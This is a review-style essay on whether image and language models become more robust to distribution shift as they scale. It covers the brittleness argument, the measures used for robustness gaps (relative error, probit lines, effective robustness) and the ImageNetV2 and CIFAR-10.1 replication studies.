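# Trends in distribution-shift robustness with scale and pretraining breadth

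## What it means to say that systems without understanding stay brittle

A machine-learning model learns its task from examples, and its accuracy usually drops on data that differ from them. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*. It is a practical problem because models in use rarely receive exactly the kind of data their developers collected. In a long-running debate about artificial intelligence, several critics hold that AI systems break on unfamiliar data because they do not understand what they process, and that making them larger will not help. The claim about size is a prediction that measurements can test.

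*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but fail on a cow at the beach. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so detecting grass worked nearly as well as detecting cows. The paper also describes a test in which BERT, a model trained on large amounts of text, had to find the correct line of reasoning in short arguments. The word "not" predicted the right option better than chance, and BERT learned to use it. When researchers removed such cues from the dataset, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

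Grass and "not" are *spurious correlations*, features that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. A model that relies on one uses a *shortcut*, which Geirhos and colleagues define as a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails on data of another kind. To show how easily this happens, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where every star sat at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but guessed at random once the layout changed, because it had learned positions. At least three rules fitted its training data (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data favored shape, the rule people have in mind.

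### In and out of distribution

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the formal definitions. Let X be the input, say a photograph, and Y the right answer. A source of data is then a joint probability distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

Test data are *in-distribution* (ID) when the joint distribution of inputs and answers is the same as in training, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is not. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, as when a classifier trained on images of dogs sitting on grass is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In a *semantic shift*, the link between input and answer changes, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown a fox.

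The argument about brittleness concerns covariate shift. The dog in the raincoat is still a dog, so a system that knew what dogs are should get it right. By contrast, a program can't answer "fox" if "fox" is not among its options, however much it understands. The cow on the beach is also a covariate shift, because it changes how often cows and sand appear together. The usual measure of lost accuracy is the *robustness gap*, which is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data and 70% on shifted data has a gap of 20 percentage points.

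These definitions assume that a model has one training set, but many current models have at least two. In *pretraining*, a model first learns from a large, mixed dataset, such as text or captioned pictures from the web. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on data for one task. Users can also skip fine-tuning and give the pretrained model a task without training it on any examples, which is *zero-shot* use. Pretraining makes it unclear what "out of distribution" means, since a model trained on web pictures has probably already been trained on pictures of cows on beaches. Researchers therefore choose a reference dataset, often ImageNet (roughly a million training photographs in about a thousand categories), and call other data OOD relative to it, whatever else the model was trained on. Under this convention, a small gap can mean either that the model handles new material well or that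 the material was not new to it.

### Kinds of shift

Researchers find or produce shifted test data in several ways:

- A re-collected test set. Researchers repeat the procedure behind an existing dataset and gather fresh examples. Nobody intends a shift, but small differences in sources and selection creep in.
- A change of place or time. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals and did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and then leaned on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Time does similar damage: Tamang and colleagues mention models of electricity demand that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads.
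- A change of style, such as photographs in training and cartoons in the test.
- Synthetic corruption. A program adds noise, blur and the like to ordinary test images. The benchmark ImageNet-C applies 15 such corruptions.
- A change in subgroup proportions. The groups stay the same and the mix changes. Suppose a face-recognition model is right 95% of the time on a group that makes up nine tenths of the data and 60% of the time on everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. On a test set with equal halves it is 77.5%, although the model does no worse on any single face.
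- A reversed spurious correlation. The cue that went with the right answer in training now goes with a wrong one, as when experimenters give a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant (standard classifiers answer "elephant"). Removing a cue sends a model that relied on it alone down to chance, as with BERT. Reversing it can send the model below chance.

Testing a model on inputs that an adversary picked to fool it measures the worst case rather than the usual loss on a new source of data.

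Some of the six kinds are better evidence about shortcuts than others. When a correlation is reversed, the experimenter knows which shortcut is being tested, and the drop in performance shows how heavily the model relied on it. A drop on a re-collected test set is harder to interpret, because the new examples may be more difficult for people as well as for machines.

### The prediction and its authors

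The prediction rests on the idea that understanding something means having a working model of it. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts pattern recognition, which finds features associated with a label or reward, with model-building, which constructs an account of objects, causes and goals that the learner can apply to new questions. One way to tell them apart is to train a network on balls bouncing in a box. If it has learned something like Newtonian mechanics, it should also cope with more balls, other shapes and a tilted box.

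Their main illustration is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo. A network practised for about 924 hours of game time, against about two hours for a professional human player, and reached less than 10% of the human's performance. Later versions reached 96%. Lake and colleagues were less concerned with the score than with the network's inflexibility. In their judgement, it would collapse without retraining if the objects changed colour or the goal became the lowest possible score. They did not measure this in Frostbite, but Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, discusses a test using another game, Breakout. Researchers at the company Vicarious shifted the height of the paddle, or put a wall in the middle of the screen, and a trained system failed.

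Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had evidence of his own from 1997, when he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, f(x) = x. The numbers were written in binary, and all the training examples were even. The networks handled some even numbers they had not seen but failed on all the odd ones, returning 14 for 15, for example. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output digit had been 0 throughout training, and it stayed 0. Marcus describes this as successful *interpolation* between known examples and failed *extrapolation* beyond them. Adding hidden units or layers did not help, nor did pretraining on odd numbers in a different context.

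This result is clean, but it is weaker evidence about scale than it may seem. The training data contained only even numbers, so they fitted two rules equally well: "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, which is 0". Distinguishing the rules would have required odd numbers. The experiment therefore shows that more of the same data, or a bigger network, does not settle which rule is right when the data fit both, but it does not show what happens when the data become broader.

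Marcus made the forecast in its strongest form two years later. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he wrote that systems without detailed, structured internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2", a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Given a prompt in which someone had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". Marcus saw some value in larger datasets and better architectures but did not think they would be enough, and he expected problems especially where real circumstances differ from the training data.

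Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar case to a general audience. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, Mitchell (2019) argues that the lack of understanding "renders these programs susceptible to unexpected errors". In one of her examples, vision programs misclassified other objects in a picture of a living room after researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner. She thought deeper networks and larger datasets alone were unlikely to solve the problem. Mitchell (2020) is more guarded in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, her account of a workshop on the subject. She writes that the lack of understanding "may underlie" the unreliability, that researchers still disagree on whether more data or more layers would fix it, and that the word "understanding" is ill-defined.

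Geirhos and colleagues make an even narrower claim about scale. They argue that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude, because very large datasets have systematic biases too. But their pessimism is limited to the amount of data, since they also report that changing the training data to block a particular shortcut has worked. They also say explicitly that neural networks may acquire high-level abilities.

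Marcus and Mitchell have both continued to make this argument as the systems improved. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus took a June 2025 paper from Apple as confirmation that large language models "still can't solve distribution shift", even when they reason step by step before answering. He called this the core weakness of neural networks, one he had been writing about for nearly 30 years. By the autumn of 2026 AI systems were producing new mathematics, and he began asking how far such results carry over. After OpenAI released a batch of them in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system could be a real step toward general intelligence, or a clever use of the proof checker Lean with no generality at all. In November Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026) called this "truly,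 genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. He stressed Alpöge's months of guidance and compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, in his view, did not generalise to much else.

He had already drawn this distinction in 2020, when he separated closed-ended problems such as games from open-ended ones such as conversation. But once research mathematics counts as closed-ended, the forecast still applies to only a much smaller set of problems. His two posts are about which fields will benefit next, which is a separate question from how accuracy on shifted data has changed.

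Mitchell now puts more emphasis on measurement. In the abstract of a December 2025 keynote, published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, she acknowledged that current systems beat people on many benchmarks of humanlike abilities but said they still struggle in unhumanlike ways on real tasks. She attributed part of the mismatch to poor experimental method. An August 2026 interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, presents her view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence", with cognitive mechanisms unlike ours, and that adequate methods for measuring it do not yet exist, which is quite different from saying that larger networks will not help.

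### The argument as premises

Put together from these texts, the argument runs:

1. The systems lack understanding. They have no working model of objects, causes and goals.
2. A system without such a model relies on surface patterns in its training data.
3. Surface patterns stop predicting the right answer when the data shift.
4. More parameters, more data and more computing power change none of this.

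Together, the four premises imply that robustness gaps will persist however large the systems become, which this report calls the *brittleness prediction*. Marcus (2020) comes closest to asserting all four. Mitchell hedged on scale, and Lake and colleagues expected future networks to gain some of the missing ingredients, whether engineers built them in or the networks learned them.

The premise that the systems lack understanding is the hardest to check, because there is no agreed test for understanding. A critic who infers this lack from the systems' failures and then uses it to explain those failures is arguing in a circle. Marcus partly avoids this by specifying that GPT-2 has no explicit common-sense knowledge, reasoning or models of the world. But his forecast covers only systems that lack these things. If a later network proved robust, one could always say that it must have acquired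 a world model, so the forecast never applied to it.

There is decent evidence that models of the 2010s relied on surface patterns, though some of it comes from adversarial tests. Marcus cites an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test, and mean accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. They designed those sentences to mislead, so an ordinary change in the source of the passages might lower accuracy much less.

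Surface patterns also still work under some shifts. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, a model generalises if the features it uses are still present after the shift. A classifier that relies on texture should lose little accuracy on photographs from another camera but a lot on line drawings.

The premise about scale contains two claims: that large systems rely on surface patterns as much as small ones do, and that the patterns they find are no more durable. Lake and colleagues themselves doubted the second claim. They accepted that, with a very large number of training examples from varied scenarios, a network might approximate an infant's reasoning about other people without learning anything about goals.

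### Three versions of the prediction

"AI systems are brittle" can mean at least three things, and a result that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

The *standing-gap* version is that the best systems of any given year do worse on shifted data than on familiar data. This is probably true but of very little use for forecasting. A model that did equally well on both, across many shifts that nobody had picked for their difficulty, would be evidence against it. Such shifts are hard to find. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that several leading models consistently got wrong. If researchers keep replacing solved tests with unsolved ones, there will be a gap every year, even if models eventually solve every test. People also take longer to recognise an object in an unexpected setting, though missing context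 hurts their accuracy much less.

The *no-shrinkage* version, that the gap on a fixed test does not narrow as models and their training data grow, is the one that evidence could refute. A gap that narrows steadily as model size increases would count against it, and a gap that stays flat over several orders of magnitude would support it. Because better models tend to score higher on everything, many studies look at *effective robustness*, the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy would predict.

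On the *coverage* version, the gap narrows only where the training data have come to include material like the test. Marcus was already near this view in 2018, when he described data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples) as a way of broadening the space of examples itself. Critics can fall back on this version whenever broad pretraining helps. Evidence would count against it if the gap narrowed on material that experimenters had deliberately kept out of training, and for it if the gain vanished once they removed the matching data. In both cases, someone has to define beforehand what counts as "like the test". That is easy with even and odd numbers, but with a few billion web pages a critic can find some resemblance after any success, and then no result could count against the claim.

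If the gap does shrink with scale, the four premises cannot all be true, and the no-shrinkage version is false for the shifts in question. This result would not show which premise failed. Larger systems may have come to understand something about cows, or they may still rely on surface patterns, but on many more of them, including some that hold on beaches as well as in fields. Both kinds of system could have the same robustness gap, since the gap is just the difference between two accuracies.

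## How a robustness gap is measured, and why the measures can disagree

Researchers combine in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in at least four ways, and the resulting measures can show opposite trends for the same models. Suppose a laboratory builds three image classifiers, each larger than the last, and tests them on an ID test set and an OOD one. Model A gets 75% of the ID images and 63.1% of the OOD images right, model B gets 90% and 82.7%, and model C gets 99% and 97.7%.

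### Points and ratios

The robustness gap, acc_ID − acc_OOD, shrinks from 11.9 percentage points for A to 7.3 for B and about 1.4 for C, so scale appears to have nearly solved the problem.

*Relative error* divides one error rate by the other:

relative error = (1 − acc_OOD) / (1 − acc_ID)

Model A is wrong on 36.9% of the shifted images and 25% of the familiar ones, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio is about 1.7 for B and 2.4 for C, so by this measure the shift seems to matter more as the models get larger.

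Both results are correct, and a little algebra connects them:

gap = ID error × (relative error − 1)

From A to C, the ID error falls by a factor of 25 while the term in brackets nearly triples, so their product, the gap, shrinks. In general, the gap narrows whenever the ID error falls by a larger factor than that term grows.

Someone deciding whether to use model C will care mostly that it fails on about 2% of shifted images, compared with 37% for A. The ratio is more informative about the mistakes that remain. About a third of A's errors on the shifted set are beyond the number expected from its error rate on familiar data, compared with more than half of C's.

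### The probit scale

The three models follow a simple rule, which becomes visible once their accuracies are on a different scale:

probit(acc_OOD) = probit(acc_ID) − 0.34

The *probit* of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. It is computed with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, often written Φ⁻¹. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. Model C's predicted OOD accuracy is found by subtracting 0.34 from 2.33 and converting the result, 1.99, back into a percentage, which gives 97.7%.

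The probit scale stretches the values near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 59% is a step of 0.23, while going from 90% to 99% is a step of 1.04. This fits the intuition that the last few points are the hardest to gain, but the main reason for using the scale is practical. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a quantity confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a limited range. A line through A and B in plain percentages would predict 94.4% for model C, over three points too low, and a negative OOD accuracy for any model below about 27% ID. Probits run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a line fitted to them never predicts an impossible accuracy.

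Miller and colleagues also found that real models fit a line much more closely after this rescaling. Some researchers instead use the logit, log(a / (1 − a)), which has a similar shape and serves the same purpose.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. They compare a model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 75% under distribution shift with one that drops from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points instead of 5. They would call the first model more robust, which comparing OOD accuracy alone would not show.

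Their solution is to ask how much OOD accuracy one should expect from a model with a given ID accuracy. They fit a function β to a set of baseline models that had no special treatment for robustness, and then measure how far a new model f lies above it:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

The result, ρ, is *effective robustness*. In the invented example, β is the probit line, so A, B and C all have an effective robustness of zero. A new model, D, that scores 75% ID and 69% OOD would have an effective robustness of about 6 points, because the line predicts 63.1% OOD at that ID accuracy.

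B is still a better choice than D for shifted data. It has no effective robustness but gets 82.7% of the shifted images right, against D's 69%. The same thing happens with real models. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked pretrained image classifiers during fine-tuning and found that their effective robustness faded while their ID and OOD accuracy both rose. An intervention can also raise ρ by making a model worse. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist adversarial inputs on a set of video frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50, a standard network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary version. For this reason, Taori and colleagues recommend also reporting the change in OOD accuracy.

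The measure is relative to a baseline. A score of zero means that a model is as robust as the baseline models at the same ID accuracy, but all of them could be quite robust or all could be fragile. The score also depends on the choice of ID test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that this choice can even reverse the conclusion when models have different training data.

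### The exponent

None of these measures includes the size of the model or the cost of training it. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, add training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which they write as F. They start from the common finding that a language model's error falls roughly as a power of compute, E = αF^(−β). Here β is a rate of improvement and has nothing to do with the baseline function above. If the errors on familiar and shifted data each follow such a law, then dividing one by the other gives another power law:

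relative error = γ · F^Δβ, where Δβ = β_ID − β_OOD

The constant γ is the initial disparity, and the exponent Δβ determines how it changes with scale. If Δβ is negative, error on the shifted data falls faster and the ratio shrinks. If Δβ is positive, the ratio grows, and if Δβ is zero, the ratio stays constant.

Suppose model B used 100 times as much compute as model A. Relative error rose from 1.48 to 1.73, so the exponent is about 0.03, or roughly 8% more relative error for each tenfold increase in compute. The exponent is positive even though both error rates fell and the gap narrowed by more than four points.

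Two models are far too few to establish a trend. Held and colleagues interpret the sign of Δβ only when it passes a significance test, and they treat the formula as an empirical description that may not hold outside the range of the data. They mostly apply it to *loss*, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct text, because loss changes more smoothly than accuracy. They prefer ratios to differences because, in large models, a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in usefulness. They accept that a large ratio may also correspond to a tiny difference once both losses are low.

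### Did the gap narrow?

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Robustness gap | Relative error | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 63.1% | 11.9 points | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 82.7% | 7.3 points | 1.7 | 0 |
| C | 99% | 97.7% | 1.4 points | 2.4 | 0 |
| D | 75% | 69% | 6 points | 1.2 | about 6 points |

From A to C, the gap narrowed in points, widened as a ratio, and remained exactly what the baseline predicts. Whether the gap narrowed therefore depends on the measure, and a study that reports only one may reach a different conclusion than it would have with another.

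The standing-gap version of the brittleness prediction needs only the robustness gap of the best available system. Model C satisfies it with 1.4 points.

The no-shrinkage version, as worded, is about the trend in the gap in points, so the move from A to C would refute it. A critic could fairly reply that C merely became better at everything and that the shift now accounts for a larger share of its mistakes. Relative error and its exponent are the right way to test that claim. But it is weaker than the original, because someone who predicted that larger systems would keep failing on unfamiliar data presumably did not mean systems that get 97.7% of that data right.

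Effective robustness is mainly relevant to the coverage version. A and D have the same ID accuracy, so general accuracy can't explain D's extra 6 points. If the only difference between them is that D had broader pretraining, the breadth helped. We can't tell from the number alone whether it helped because the pretraining data included material similar to the test data.

### Ceilings and floors

No model can score above 100%, so gaps tend to close as accuracy approaches that limit. On the invented line, the gap is 0.6 points at 1% ID accuracy, peaks at 13.5 points at about 57%, and then shrinks. Researchers who followed a series of models from 1% to 57% would report that scale widens the gap, while researchers who started at 57% would report that scale narrows it, even though the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy would be the same in both studies.

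A weak model can look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. A classifier that guesses at random has no gap. In *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict trajectories, every learned model performed substantially better than a naive baseline but lost more performance than the baseline when the data shifted. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which applies image shifts at several strengths, found larger classifiers more robust but attributed part of the gain to their higher ID accuracy. Its ranking of models by lost accuracy also changed with the type and strength of the shift.

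Effective robustness controls for ID accuracy, but its maximum possible value still shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Model D lies 0.16 above the line on the probit scale, which corresponds to 6 points at 75% ID accuracy. At 99%, the same gap would correspond to less than one point. A drop in effective robustness among very accurate models may therefore reflect only this limit.

One remedy is to calculate how much of a result high accuracy would produce by itself. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) did this for a related measure in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They presented each question to language models in 24 ways, varying the wording, examples or settings, and counted how often all 24 answers agreed. If every answer were an independent draw with a 96% chance of being right, all 24 would be right only about 38% of the time. On an easy task, classifying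 film reviews, the models scored 95–97%, and all 24 answers agreed on 81–94% of the questions. Independent draws would have agreed on only 33–54%, so high accuracy alone does not explain the result. However, this baseline is easy to exceed, because some reviews are easy to classify however they are presented, and so the answers would not be expected to be independent.

### When the shifted test is simply harder

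The other hazard is that the shifted test set may contain harder images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If the shifted test has the same spread of difficulty but a higher average, the result is a probit line with a slope of 1 and a negative intercept, the same form as the invented line. Harder images alone could therefore cause a loss of 0.34 on the probit scale, even if no shortcut failed.

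Recht and colleagues also showed that a seemingly minor choice in building a test set can accidentally change its difficulty. They collected new ImageNet test images from Flickr and asked crowd workers which ones showed the intended object. From the same pool they built three test sets, all with checked labels, which differed in how many workers had to agree on an image. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest agreement, 3.2 points lower on the middle set and 11.8 points lower on the set with the lowest agreement, a range of about 14 points. Later studies generally use the lowest-agreement set, known as ImageNetV2, because its level of agreement is closest to the original's.

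Researchers take equal accuracy on the original and shifted tests as the ideal because people have come close to it. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) found that five trained people scored about equally on the original ImageNet test and ImageNetV2, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. The new test therefore seems to be harder only for models. Researchers can't check this for a shifted test that has no human scores.

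Measuring the difficulty of test images with the models themselves only partly explains a robustness gap. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained a group of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and gave each test image a confusion score based on how uncertain the group's averaged prediction was during training. The mean score was 0.36 on the original test and between 0.54 and 0.64 on three shifted ones, and images with high scores accounted for most of the lost accuracy. But an image may confuse the networks because it is blurry or because their training data contained nothing like it, and only the second is what critics mean by brittleness.

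Some images are "hard" only because their labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked the labels of ImageNet's original test images against later human labels. About 11% of all the images were mislabeled, compared with 61% of the images that all 66 conventionally trained classifiers got wrong. Benchmarks that keep only the images models fail on can therefore end up with an excess of mislabeled images, although Guo found no such excess in ImageNet-A.

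Correcting the labels can change the sign of a result. On the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, corrected labels raised the effective robustness of 22 image-text models from −3.7 to +2.1 points. But many of those corrections came from AI judges. On the half of the benchmark that people had relabeled, the figure rose only from −12.5 to −8.4. Even that deficit is hard to interpret, because ImageNet-Hard's builders kept the images that CLIP, an image-text model, got wrong.

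## Comparisons of image classifiers trained on the same data

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups tested large collections of image classifiers on shifted data. Most of these classifiers were trained on the same data, so the comparisons are good evidence about the effects of model size and design but weak evidence about the effects of broad pretraining. The prevailing view at the time was that classifiers with higher accuracy on unshifted data were also predictably more accurate on shifted data, and that almost nothing made them more robust than this trend predicted.

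### Two rebuilt test sets

This work began with a concern that classifiers were overfitting to the few test sets researchers had been tuning them against for about ten years. To check for this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points across a broad range of networks. The researchers attributed the drop more to small differences in the images than to overfitting, and called accuracy figures "brittle and susceptible to even minute natural variations".

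A year later Recht and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale and added ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 they drew new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection the original dataset came from, and matched the original's keywords within each category. Two graduate students on the team did the job of the original labelers. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

The Flickr photographs for ImageNetV2 dated from roughly the same years as the originals. At least ten crowd workers saw each photograph in a grid of 48, and the share who clicked on it is its *selection frequency*. For each category, the team drew ten images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images, for a total of 10,000. They then removed wrong labels by hand.

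Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model had the right answer among its first five guesses 96% of the time on the old test and 90% on the new one, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The table lists some first-guess accuracies. Relative error and the loss on the probit scale are calculated from the accuracies on the two tests.

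| Dataset | Model | Old test | New test | Gap (points) | Relative error | Probit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
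| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.45 |

The models kept almost the same ranking on the new tests, and their accuracies lay close to a straight line:

CIFAR-10: acc_new = 1.69 · acc_old − 72.7%

ImageNet: acc_new = 1.11 · acc_old − 20.2%

A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues took this as strong evidence against the overfitting they were looking for. If developers had merely fitted their models to the old test, later models would have gained less and less on the new one. They acknowledged that the slope would not reveal overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount. Chance could not explain the drop either, since random variation with 10,000 images is only about one point in each direction. They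 concluded that the models failed to generalize to the new images, which were slightly harder.

They also wrote that robustness improves with accuracy. This is true when the accuracy drop is measured in percentage points, and the improvement is large on CIFAR-10. But on the probit scale, a simple classifier built on random features and the best network of 2018 both dropped by 0.45 on CIFAR-10, so the steep slope in percentage points is almost entirely an effect of accuracy approaching 100%. On ImageNet, the probit drop grew slightly between AlexNet and PNASNet.

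### How much of the fall came from the selection of images

Matching selection frequencies turned out to have a flaw, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain with two piles of coins in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. To match pile A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the pile B coins that land heads each time. About one fair coin in a thousand passes. It has the same record as a pile A coin, but it will still land tails half the time on later flips.

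The ten crowd workers are the ten flips. ImageNet's original images had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr pool contained many unclear ones. So when seven or eight workers out of ten clicked on a Flickr image, it was more likely to be a mediocre image with a lucky score than an ImageNet image with the same score was. In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues derive how far the matching succeeds with n workers:

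share of new images that follow the intended distribution = n / (n + α + β)

The constants α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the Flickr pool. If both are 2, then with ten workers, 71% of the test set follows the distribution its builders wanted and the other 29% follows the unfiltered pool. Adding workers reduces the bias, but no finite number removes it.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new workers. ImageNetV2 had a slightly higher average selection frequency in the original measurements, 73% against 71%, but a lower one in the new measurements, 80.7% against 85.2%. They also reran the matching on the original data with five workers per image instead of ten, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected from the coin argument.

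Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the matching had worked. Reweighting the images by the new selection frequencies cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers are still noisy, and correcting for that noise reduced the gap to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. They thought some of the remaining gap might also be bias, for instance because some workers click more readily than others.

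This correction weakens an argument on each side of the brittleness debate. It removes about 70% of the best-known natural robustness gap. It also lowers the slope of the ImageNet line from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09), so there is no longer clear evidence that the gap was shrinking as models improved.

A later objection is that ImageNet allows only one correct answer per image, so a classifier that answers "mug" for a photograph of a mug beside a laptop gets no credit if the label is "laptop". According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), nearly half of the images in ImageNetV2 have at least two valid labels, and models score consistently better on images with only one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) finds that images with multiple valid labels are more common in ImageNetV2 than in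 the original test set, and attributes a substantial part of the drop in accuracy between the two to these images.

How far this excuses the models depends on what one expects of them. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that using images fewer people recognise at a glance is still a kind of shift. But people scored about the same on both tests, so the models probably still have some weakness that people don't share, though it is likely to be much smaller than 12 points.

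### Attempts to beat the line

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions to see whether anything moves models above the line rather than just along it, as ordinary progress does. The classifiers included 78 models with standard training, 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. Most of the test conditions were synthetic, such as blur, artificial snow and adversarial changes. Seven used unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, frames from videos, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes and poses.

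Few of the deliberate attempts to improve robustness worked on unmodified images. Many methods made models more robust to synthetic changes, but this was only weakly related to robustness to natural changes. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on corrupted images and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

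Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) reached a similar result with a different design. They trained models on images from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and tested them on a source not used in training. Researchers had designed many algorithms for this task, meant to find features that hold across all the sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare eight of these algorithms with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of them. It also beat earlier published results on four standard datasets by about one to two points, probably in part because many of the earlier studies had used smaller networks.

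Some researchers disagreed at the time. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that larger models and artificially altered training images improved robustness to real-world shifts, "contrary to claims in prior work". Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that robustness improved significantly when both the model and its training set grew.

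The disagreement is partly about measurement and partly substantive. Taori and colleagues list the study by Hendrycks and colleagues among those that count any gain in OOD accuracy as robustness, even where higher ID accuracy would predict the same gain. But Taori and colleagues themselves measured 11.2 points of effective robustness for a model trained with two of these image-altering methods on ImageNet-R, a test of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points. Hendrycks and colleagues found that some methods consistently help when texture or fine image detail changes, but not for other shifts, such as a change in geographic location. A method seems to help when its training images vary in the same way as the test images, and nobody knew what had changed in ImageNetV2.

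ImageNet-A gave the most misleading picture of progress because it includes only photographs that one particular network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. As a result, models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5%, the rate for random guessing among the dataset's 200 categories, while for the most accurate models each further point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Brittleness could therefore look like a hopeless problem or a vanishing one, depending on which models were compared.

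Only more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and it helped very little on ImageNetV2. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 had 2.1 points of effective robustness, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. Of two networks that drew on the same Google collection of 300 million images, one had 1.1 points of effective robustness and the other had -0.2.

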